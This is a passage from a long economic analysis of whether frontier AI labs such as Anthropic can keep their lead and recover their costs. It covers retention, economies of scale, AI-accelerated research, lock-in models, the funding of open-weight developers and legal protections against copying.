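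Axios also reported a consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be nearly three times the average monthly spending of Anthropic's five largest customers, so it needs better evidence than a second-hand account. The rest of the report is mainly opinions and warnings, with no figures for how many companies cut their bills.

Anthropic's sales grew by $5.4 billion in the following quarter, so any cuts in customers' spending were much smaller than the new spending. The pressure may instead explain part of the $600 million that Anthropic gave up in price cuts and discounts that quarter. A customer who gets a discount by threatening to leave still counts as retained.

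### Where payment lasts

Customers have the strongest reasons to keep paying for coding agents, because programmers find more work for them as they improve and because a failed task costs far more than the tokens. But that money goes to whichever model is best. Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months, so even the customers who stayed had mostly switched to newer models. A lab that fell behind could lose its programming customers to a rival within a quarter or two, while the industry as a whole would still earn money from them.

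API sales to resellers are the most exposed to competition from open-weight models. Resellers have a large bill to cut, engineers who can adapt a model, and a supplier that may enter their market. Large companies that buy Claude for their own staff have much less reason to leave. That may matter more over time than the lack of a contract, because spending with Anthropic seems to be growing fastest among customers outside its top five.

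Subscriptions from offices and individuals are the steadiest income, but they don't cover operating expenses. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $3.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, enough to cover roughly a fifth of the company's $17.5 billion of operating expenses for the quarter. Anthropic needs customers who pay by use to keep finding more for its models to do, and most of those customers can stop at any time.

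## What could keep a lab ahead of its imitators?

Few of a frontier lab's customers have promised to stay, so the lab needs an advantage to keep them when rivals offer something similar. Investors, economists and the labs have proposed several. Some, such as owning more computers, would help Google at least as much as Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Scale of computing

A frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford to develop one, which should limit competition. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, found significant economies of scale and scope in the costs of large models. A company that has paid for chips, data and researchers can spread the cost over many customers and products, so a few firms may come to dominate the market. *AI monopolies*, a summary of the paper by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, adds that developers will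 have growing reasons to combine with chip makers and companies that sell consumer products.

The market did not look like a monopoly when Korinek and Vipra studied it. Their evidence includes prices close to cost and a company that took 17 months from its start to reach the top, according to *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki page on their paper.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained how a market can have fierce competition but few firms. If a product costs a fixed amount to develop, a bigger market has room for more firms. But if firms can win customers by spending more on quality, they spend more as the market grows, so the cost of competing rises along with sales and the number of firms stays small.

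In a simple version of the model, N equally good firms share yearly sales of S, and each earns S/N² after serving costs. A product twice as good costs 2^β times as much to develop. Each firm improves its product until another dollar of development would bring in less than a dollar, by which point it has spent

F = 2S(N − 1)² ÷ (βN³)

The firm covers this cost if S/N² is at least F, which simplifies to

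β ≥ 2(N − 1)² ÷ N

S has dropped out, so the number of firms that can survive does not depend on the size of the market. If β is 2, doubling quality quadruples the cost, and the market has room for two firms but not three. The table compares such a market with one where development always costs $10 billion. All the numbers are invented.

| Yearly sales | Firms that survive at a fixed $10bn | Firms that survive when β = 2 | Development cost of each when β = 2 | Profit of each when β = 2 |
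|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80bn | 2 | 2 | $10bn | $10bn |
| $800bn | 8 | 2 | $100bn | $100bn |

Sutton's result is encouraging for the leading labs, but it assumes that every firm pays for its own quality. Suppose a third company enters the $80 billion market and matches the two leaders' quality for $1 billion. Each of the three then earns $8.9 billion after serving costs. The imitator makes a profit of $7.9 billion, and each leader loses $1.1 billion unless it cuts its development spending.

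Scale therefore protects a lab only if imitators need nearly as much of it. So far they have needed much less. Z.ai and MiniMax together had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, and Z.ai's best model in June was only about six months behind. Scale seems to protect a lab better from companies trying to take the lead than from those content to follow.

Anthropic also rents most of its computing capacity. PitchBook reports that SpaceX, whose xAI division develops competing models, supplies Anthropic with more than 220,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimated that moving out quickly would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Google, which has its own chips and data centres, announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cites this as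 a reason Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

Gryc argues that companies that own data centres will win in the long run, because a lab's costs rise with its sales if it rents, so it can't widen its margin. But according to its accounts, Anthropic widened its gross margin from 12% to 85% in a year while renting nearly everything. Owning chips would save Anthropic the profit it pays to the companies it rents from, but would leave it with idle equipment if demand fell.

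### Staying ahead without a fixed advantage

Nicolas thinks labs don't need a moat as long as they stay ahead by releasing better models. Corporate spending is consistent with this view, since by Nicolas's figures Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of what companies spend on AI, up from 67% a year earlier.

Nicolas doesn't explain why the same labs should keep winning. If a lab had an 80% chance of producing the best model in each round, and one round did not affect the next, it would win six in a row only 26% of the time. At one release every eight weeks, six rounds take less than a year. A long winning streak therefore needs some advantage, such as more compute or better research tools, and Nicolas's case depends on how strong that advantage is.

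A lab doesn't have to win every round, though. Anthropic's sales grew by almost half in the third quarter, even though users disliked several of its models. One poor round slowed its growth but did not drive most of its customers away.

The larger weakness is that the lab has to pay for its lead again with every new model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 70 cents on research for every dollar it had left after serving customers. This spending has to continue because, as Azhar found, most of the company's revenue comes from its newest models. In Sutton's model, such recurring spending also keeps competitors out. The lab would be in trouble only if it had to keep spending this way and its imitators did not.

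### AI that speeds up its developer's research

The cost would matter less if a lab's own models made its research faster than anyone else's. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a plan to do this by "closing the loop", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described in June 2026 as a possible future stage. A lab with a stronger model would improve the next one faster, so a small lead could grow.

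Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Its staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI tools, according to 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's essay. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

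The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main numbers. Scores on Anthropic's ability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

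Tadepalli's model of research gives a rough check on METR's figure of 1.9. If each researcher did four times as much work with the same computers, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). This also shows how eight times the code could be consistent with only twice the progress. The two figures may agree partly by luck, since the fourfold increase is a self-estimate and the 0.55 is an assumption.

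METR's estimate has a wide margin of error. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

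Faster research protects a lab's lead only if its rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose a follower needs six months of research at the old pace to reach the leader's current level. If only the leader speeds up, to 1.9 times the old pace, it makes 1.9 years' worth of progress in the next year while the follower makes one, and the gap widens by almost a year's work. If both speed up equally, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's current level in a little over three months. The leader would then have about half as long to recover its training costs.

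Rivals can already get much of the same help, since anyone can pay for Claude Code and every frontier lab has its own coding agents. Anthropic's exclusive advantages are its unreleased models and what it has learned about using them. It seems to value that knowledge, because it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the deletions covered information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

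### Know-how tied to one model

A company that builds a product on Claude also learns where Claude tends to fail, which instructions work and how to test the results, and some of that knowledge is useless with another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally models how this knowledge helps a lab keep customers and how openness makes it easier for them to leave.

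In the model, a developer sells access over two periods to one customer, who adapts the developer's model for an application and pays a fee for each unit of use. In the second period an equally capable rival appears and charges a low fee. Experience with the first developer's model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model. Public resources, such as published weights, documentation and tools, make both models cheaper to adapt. At equal fees, the customer stays if

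k × Q ≥ η

Q is how much the customer used the model in the first period, k is how much is learned from each unit of use, and η is how open the developer has been.

Xu and colleagues' main result is that the most profitable degree of openness can fall and then rise as learning gets stronger. They call the developer's three possible strategies Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which openness can be at most 1.5 and the developer can charge either 2.5 or 0.5.

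| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Revenue over both periods | Customer stays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 | No |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 | Yes |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 9.0 | Yes |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer isn't worth it, so the developer makes all its resources public, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes much less, so that the rival's model stays expensive to adapt. When learning is stronger still, the developer does better with a low fee, because the customer then uses the model far more and learns enough to stay, even though most of the resources are public.

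Given these strategies, a rule that forced developers to be fully open could backfire. In the bottom row, the developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would go back to the high fee, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss outweighs what customers later gain from being able to switch more easily.

The fee in the second period is discouraging for a lab trying to recover its costs. Within the range that Xu and colleagues study, the customer who stays pays no more than the rival charges, so the lab's know-how wins it the sale but doesn't let it charge a premium. Their economic model also leaves out development costs and assumes that both developers' AI models are equally capable and that the customer thinks only about the current period. A closed lab that publishes little can easily meet the condition for keeping the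 customer, as long as it matches the rival's price and quality.

The customer's know-how may also transfer to a rival's AI model. In an extension of the model that allows this, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer. Coding agents could also make switching easier by doing some of the work of moving an application from one AI model to another.

PitchBook and Gryc disagree about how much this matters for Claude Code. PitchBook says programmers have built it so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that a better rival model would not displace it. Gryc replies that almost nothing stops a competitor from building similar tools around a model, citing OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes. Neither measures the cost of switching. The work Anthropic seems to have lost to OpenAI in the third quarter suggests that the cost is low for some customers.

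Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment that could settle the question. Researchers would give teams of developers different amounts of experience with one model, then set them new tasks with that model and with another, and compare how much work each team needed to reach the same quality. The difference would show how much of their know-how customers lose when they switch models.

### Data from use

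A lab with many users can see where its model fails and train the next one to do better, which should attract more users. Code assistants produce especially useful data, because programmers accept or reject each suggestion.

But the data often goes to someone else. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, using an AI model makes the customer better at adapting it and leaves the AI model itself unchanged. When a programmer rejects a suggestion in Cursor, Cursor can learn from it. By default, Anthropic and OpenAI have not trained on business customers' data. A lab that sells its own agent, such as Claude Code, sees more of how people use its model than one that only answers requests through an API.

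Little in the market's history suggests that volume of use decides which lab leads. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in coding. Chinese labs with far fewer paying customers have stayed within months of the frontier, though if Anthropic's accusations are right, they made up for some of the missing data by collecting Claude's answers. Data on one valuable kind of work may still help a lab improve at it, but nobody outside the labs can measure by how much.

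### Trust, security and liability

Banks, hospitals and law firms may pay more for a supplier they trust. inter.capital, an investment site, says Anthropic has become the default choice in regulated industries because of its legal form, its safety research and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The site offers no evidence that buyers chose Claude for these reasons rather than because the model was better.

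According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally appoint and remove a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads this to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so customers who pay extra for independent oversight have reason to check how independent it is.

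A lab could also accept some liability for its model's failures. Suppose its model and a rival's both fail on 20% of tasks, each failure costs the customer $500, and the lab promises to repay half. On average, the promise saves the customer $50 a task and costs the lab the same. The lab profits from it only if the customer will pay more than $50 a task to reduce the risk. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could sell the same promise.

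Security can even favour the open-weight model. A hospital that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a coalition that included model developers and cloud firms argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of what they build. Some buyers worry about Chinese developers, which helps American labs until an American open-weight model is good enough for those buyers.

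### Distribution through existing products

Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, phones and office software, and Microsoft can do the same with its Copilot assistants. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, which is good evidence that this kind of distribution attracts users.

It is weaker evidence that distribution brings in money. If Anthropic and OpenAI take 86% of corporate spending on AI, Google, Microsoft and everyone else share the remaining 14%, even though Google and Microsoft have some of the best sales channels in the world. This measure may understate their position, because a company that adds AI to its office software without a separate charge may record no AI revenue.

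A distributor can also profit without owning the best model. Microsoft can profit from whichever model GitHub Copilot's users choose, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all keep a share of the money when they sell Claude. Customers who buy through a cloud company may be more loyal to that company than to Claude.

Nicolas compares AI to email and text messaging, where a few companies have built enormous businesses on standards anyone can use. The comparison is more encouraging for companies with popular products than for those that paid to develop the underlying technology. OpenAI comes closest to being both kinds of company. Gryc thinks its work on consumer products, voice and hardware gives it clearer moats than Anthropic has.

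### Keeping the best models private

Rivals need access to a model to distil it, so a lab could keep its strongest model in-house for research and sell only weaker ones, or restrict the strongest to customers it has checked. Anthropic already holds back three models, though it has not said this is to prevent copying.

Holding a finished model back for a month could cost the illustrative lab its profit. The lab spends $3 billion on each model and sells it for six months. With a three-month lead, the model earns $150 million more than it cost. If followers depend on the model's answers, they can't start until it goes on sale, so the delay leaves the lead at three months. If they make most of their progress on their own, they arrive on the same date as before, the lead shrinks to two months, and the model earns $600 million less than it cost.

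Whether secrecy is profitable therefore depends on how much of the imitators' progress comes from copying, and Anthropic and Lambert disagree about that. A private model also has to compete with the best models other labs sell. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2, so a lab that waits too long may find that a rival has already sold customers an equally good model.

### What a deliberate delay costs

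In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out a plan for slowing AI development and said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth of a 12-month lead and nearly a quarter of a six-month one.

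Slower development would save money. If the illustrative lab added six weeks to each of its six-month cycles, it would develop about 1.6 models a year instead of two and spend roughly a fifth less. Anthropic won't save that much, because its research continues during the delay and it has to pay for most of its contracted computers whether or not it trains on them.

How a delay affects the lab's lead depends on whether others wait too. If the illustrative lab launches a model six weeks late, the old model earns about $0.2 billion more at its halved price. If the followers also wait, the lab loses nothing. If they still reach the new level on their original date, the new model's lead drops from 3 months to about 1.6, and it earns about $1.0 billion less. The net loss would be about $0.8 billion if only the lab delayed.

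*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that the real loss may be much smaller. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose modelling found that the pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The modelling didn't forecast Anthropic's sales, but a lab plausibly loses little ground while its research continues. Roger Dearnaley noted in a reply to StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work, which could slow it more.

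Amodei also proposes a rule that would affect the race more, requiring a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The rule would also weaken the advantage Anthropic hopes to gain by closing the loop. Moonshot took 64 days from the release of Fable 5.1 to match it with K3.1 Pro, so a developer outside the rule could be using a similarly strong model for its own research before the wait ended or soon after. The lab would have a head start, because the wait would begin when it finished the model, often some time before the model went on sale.

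Anthropic itself described this problem in June, warning that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever keeps training while others pause may take the lead. In October Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, but only by six weeks and with a stronger model already in reserve.

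### Which advantages have evidence behind them

The advantage with the strongest evidence is customers' willingness to pay for the best current model, which shows in Anthropic's accounts and in the two leading labs' growing share of corporate spending. But a lab has to keep spending to have the best model. Scale clearly keeps most companies from competing for the lead, but it has not kept followers more than months behind. Distribution reliably brings in users, but mostly for companies that already had them.

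METR has measured faster research at Anthropic, which is some evidence for closing the loop, but there is no evidence yet that the gain belongs to Anthropic alone. The theory that know-how tied to one model keeps a lab ahead is sound, but nobody has measured the effect directly. The claims for data and trust rest mainly on plausible stories, and no lab has shown that secrecy makes up for the sales it loses. An investor who needs a lab to recover its costs for a decade is therefore relying on advantages that are either temporary or unproven. It would be safer to assume that the lab will have to outspend its followers for as long as it wants to charge more than they do.

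## Who pays for open-weight models, and will they keep coming?

Frontier labs have to outspend their followers only while someone funds those followers. An open-weight model costs much less to develop than a frontier one, but its developer still has to pay for computing power and researchers, and then lets anyone download the model. If that money ran out, fewer close substitutes would appear, and Anthropic and OpenAI would face less pressure on their prices. How long developers keep releasing open-weight models depends on what they get in return.

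### What a company gains by giving a model away

Some companies publish models because they sell something people need to run them. Economists call products that people use together complements. People buy more ink when printers are cheap, so an ink company wants printers to be as cheap as possible. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) lists selling complements among the reasons big companies support open models.

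A release pays for itself this way if

X × s × m ≥ D

D is the development cost, as before, and X is the extra money people spend on the complement because the model is free. The company that released the model receives a share s of that money and earns a margin m on that share.

Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers who run them on its cloud. Hypothetically, if a free Qwen model led people to spend an extra $10 billion on cloud computing, and Alibaba received 30% of that at a 20% margin, it would earn $600 million and could justify spending up to that much on the model. But Alibaba earns nothing from customers who run Qwen on Amazon's machines instead.

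Nvidia benefits no matter which cloud the customer chooses. If half of the same $10 billion were spent on chips and Nvidia sold 80% of them at a 50% margin, it would earn $2 billion. Lambert argued on Interconnects that Nvidia "has the one great reason to be open". Nvidia's open Nemotron models come with much of the data used to train them.

Meta doesn't sell cloud computing, but it can gain from weakening its rivals. In the earlier worked example, an open-weight model that no customer used still cut the most a lab could charge from $150 a task to $42.50. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so lower model prices cost it little but cost OpenAI a lot, and OpenAI now competes with Meta for advertisers. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that Meta earns nothing directly from either its closed model or its free one.

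Meta's licence for its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, suggests that the company has aims beyond undercutting rivals. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta above a threshold of $20 million, according to Lambert. If Meta only wanted to push prices down, it would let the biggest hosts sell the model as cheaply as they could. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, also gives a national reason for open models. He expects them to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

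Developers also gain users who do some of their research for them. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, Sequoia Capital reports. By August, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 150,000 of them. A lab short of chips can learn from these users' experiments. Publishing models may also attract researchers who want others to see their work, though that is harder to measure.

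Users and publicity can also attract investors. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation soon after it launched Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). A closed model of the same ability might have impressed investors just as much, so the raise can't be credited entirely to the free weights.

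One reader of Interconnects argues that the Chinese state can absorb the losses and is giving models away so that American labs can't recoup their training costs. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, did join the investors who put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). But Moonshot's other named backers are mostly private, and Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. Chinese regulators have also made fundraising harder. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company before filing for a listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. State support could still be larger than it looks, because cheap electricity or computing from local governments would not show up in these deals.

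Even generous government support would not guarantee free models. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a subsidy for using AI can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

### Selling a model that anyone can host

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have no larger business to pay for their research, so they sell access to the same models they give away. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in 2026 and now publish accounts. The table uses three Chinese reports: Bu's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) and ifeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Zhipu's figures are converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

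| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140m | $117m | $16.3bn |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% | 85% |
| Revenue less direct costs | $37m | $21m | $13.9bn |
| Research and development | $313m | $297m | $9.7bn |
| Share of research covered | 12% | 7% | 143% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu both spent more than $2 on research for every dollar of sales. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* emphasises that MiniMax's net loss shrank by 11%, to $358 million. It shrank because of items such as changes in the value of the company's financial liabilities, which also caused Anthropic's large net loss. Excluding those items, as well as share-based pay and listing costs, MiniMax's loss more than doubled to $293 million. Zhipu's loss, similarly adjusted, rose by 12% to about $288 million.

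Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue came from its API and related services, where its gross margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6% in a year. Zhipu also cut the cost of serving a token by 80% from the start of the year to the summer. If it was only breaking even on each token in January, a 24.6% margin implies that its revenue per token fell by almost three-quarters, so customers received most of the savings. Sellers of open-weight models have little choice but to pass on savings, because other hosts can undercut them, as one did to DeepSeek in July.

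Sales have since grown very fast. Zhipu's revenue in August was almost as much as in the whole first half, or $1.6 billion annualized. MiniMax's annualized revenue that month was $800 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Six months of sales at August's pace and the first half's margins would cover about 63% of Zhipu's research spending and 24% of MiniMax's, if neither company raised that spending.

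To cover its other operating costs as well, Zhipu would need run-rate revenue of about $2.9 billion, or 1.8 times August's level. That is plausible, since its run-rate revenue grew by 60% between early July and the end of August. But its research spending rose by a third in a year, and a better model will cost more to train. MiniMax would need about four times its August sales to pay for research alone.

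Moonshot has filed confidentially for its listing and has not published accounts. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (Li, 2026) cites someone close to the company who put its run-rate revenue above $300 million in mid-June, with more than 70% coming from the API. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which attracted more demand than its computers could easily handle. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company may list in both cities, partly because it needs cash.

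For now, investors are paying for most of this research. At the end of August, Zhipu's stock market value was about $71 billion. At that price, it could cover a year of adjusted losses at the first-half rate by selling new shares worth less than 1% of the company. But its shares had fallen 60% from their June peak. If they fell back to January's offer price, Zhipu would have to sell about 8% of the company each year to cover the same losses.

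Moonshot raised more than $5.5 billion between May and July. That would last almost three years if it lost $2 billion a year, more than three times as much as Zhipu. DeepSeek was also seeking money in June, at a valuation of $59 billion (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*), and by September its valuation was about $74 billion. Investors have kept bidding "even as open-weight AI loses money" (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*).

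### More releases, tighter terms

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. In August it released the weights of Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark. In October it launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) called this a reversal.

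Wang told reporters that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had recently suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their strongest models secret. In practice, Meta gives away a model weaker than its best. OpenAI similarly sells closed flagship models and in 2025 released gpt-oss, a weaker family, under a permissive licence.

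Other American companies have published more open-weight models. The start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Google released Gemma 4 under a standard permissive licence, whereas the terms of earlier Gemma models let the company restrict their use remotely. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta's release had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models.

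Meanwhile, several of the strongest open-weight models now come with conditions, which Lambert's lecture compares.

| Model | Main condition for large companies |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | None beyond keeping the licence notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review above a $10 billion threshold |
| Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open | Separate agreement for hosting services above $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | Separate agreement above $20 million a year |

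Zhipu added its condition between GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, so a developer may find it hard to make a foreign host pay. But Moonshot is already negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of their revenue from hosting Kimi. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta describes its terms as "limited" and says many developers can use the model for free.

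A revenue share would raise the lowest price a host can charge for the model. If a host pays $1 to serve a million tokens and owes the developer a hypothetical 20% of its sales, it has to charge at least $1.25 to break even. On sales of $1 billion, the developer would receive $200 million, about a third of Zhipu's annual research spending.

Closed labs would gain little from this on work where their models succeed much more often. In the earlier example, the open-weight model's price would rise from $5 to $6.25 a task, but the most a closed lab could charge would rise only from $42.50 to $43.75, because most of that maximum comes from the closed model's higher success rate. For simple work that both models do equally well, the most a closed lab could charge is the open-weight price, so it would rise by a quarter.

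A developer can also sell a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited only 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 days with K3.1 Pro, so other hosts could offer the models soon after it did. The French lab Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October before its weights were available. Meta took about six months to publish an open version of Muse Spark. If Moonshot waited as long, an open-weight model that now trails the frontier by two or three months would trail by eight or nine, unless customers treated Moonshot's API as an equally good substitute.

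Gaps between releases are easy to misread. In mid-October, Lambert wondered why Moonshot and Zhipu had released no major model since the summer, and six days later Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro.

### Customers whom closed labs don't serve

Open-weight models take some sales from closed ones, but they also reach buyers who would not have bought a closed model. Muse Spark Open can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so even a small law firm or clinic could keep its files in-house. Other companies want to change the weights, or keep a particular version for years without depending on a lab that might withdraw it.

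OpenRouter's October figures give a rough idea of how much of this use is new. Of every 100 million paid tokens, customers bought 70 million from open-weight models at $0.084 per million and 30 million from closed models at $0.52 per million. If open-weight models disappeared and their users had to pay $0.52, the higher estimate of price elasticity, 1.11, implies that they would use 87% fewer tokens and that closed labs' revenue on OpenRouter would rise by 31%. The lower estimate from the same study, 0.55, implies 63% fewer tokens and an 86% rise in revenue.

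Both results suggest that most open-weight use depends on low prices and that closed labs lose substantial money to it. They probably overstate the loss, because neither estimate came from a price change this large and many users would move to a cheap closed model instead of paying $0.52. Nagle and Yue's 2025 estimate was far lower because open-weight models had a smaller share then.

New users help frontier labs only if some of them later pay for a stronger model. A company might try an idea on a free model, find that it works, and buy Claude for the difficult cases. Cursor instead started with frontier models and then built its own on Kimi. It is unclear how often each happens, but this matters more to the labs than the total number of tokens.

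### If the leaders or the followers run short of money

Followers learn from the leaders' methods and, to a disputed extent, from the answers of the leaders' models. If frontier labs cut research because they could not recover their costs, followers would have less to learn from and would slow down too, but this would not restore the leaders' prices.

If the leaders slowed down, followers that got all their progress from them would slow down as much and stay about as many months behind. The same number of months would then mean a smaller gap in ability, so the newest closed model would command a smaller premium than before. Followers that made some progress on their own would narrow the gap further.

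The leaders would also be spending less, so they would have less to recover. If the illustrative lab halved its $3 billion development cost, it would need only $1.5 billion in sales after serving costs to break even. Frontier labs that cannot afford the current pace are therefore more likely to slow down than to disappear, and the public would have to wait longer for better models.

Frontier labs would benefit more directly if the followers ran short of money. With a two-month lead, the illustrative lab falls $0.6 billion short on each model. If some open-weight developers gave up and the lead grew to four months, the lab would make $0.9 billion on each, provided that no other frontier lab matched it first. Higher prices would then attract new followers, so the gain might not last.

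The followers' losses are small enough for others to keep covering them. Zhipu and MiniMax had combined adjusted losses of about $580 million in the first half of 2026, 6% of what Anthropic spent on research in the same period. Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia can fund open-weight models from their other businesses for as long as they see a reason to.

Independent developers need to reduce their losses eventually. They can charge hosts, delay releasing their weights, keep their best models private or stop releasing models, and any of these would raise the price of the closest substitute for a frontier model. Companies with another business to support can keep giving models away, but they have reasons to hold back their strongest ones. Meta has changed its release policy twice in 2026.

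The evidence suggests that companies will keep releasing open-weight models, though these will be some way behind the best closed ones and carry more conditions for large hosts. Abilities that several companies have already published will probably stay cheap, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A frontier lab would be unwise to plan on its followers running out of money in 2027, because Moonshot has raised enough for several years of large losses and Zhipu's sales are growing quickly. Beyond 2027, the forecast depends on share prices and decisions by a handful of companies. A government ban could end the supply much faster than a shortage of money would, and Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models.

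## Can copying be prevented?

A government ban could block access to open-weight models, but frontier labs have more direct ways to protect themselves. They can sue companies that copy their models, ask governments to punish those companies, or make it harder to copy the models through their services. American courts have little power over developers in China, so the labs depend mostly on technical defences, which began to show some effect in late 2026.

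### What the law protects

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The distillation campaigns Anthropic alleges would have broken both rules. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a developer who buys a collection of Claude's answers from a customer and trains on it isn't bound by Anthropic's terms.

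Copyright would bind everyone, but it probably doesn't cover a model's answers. In 2025 a US appeals court held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not, on its own, make someone the author of the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also give their customers any rights in the answers, so neither lab would own the copyright even if one existed.

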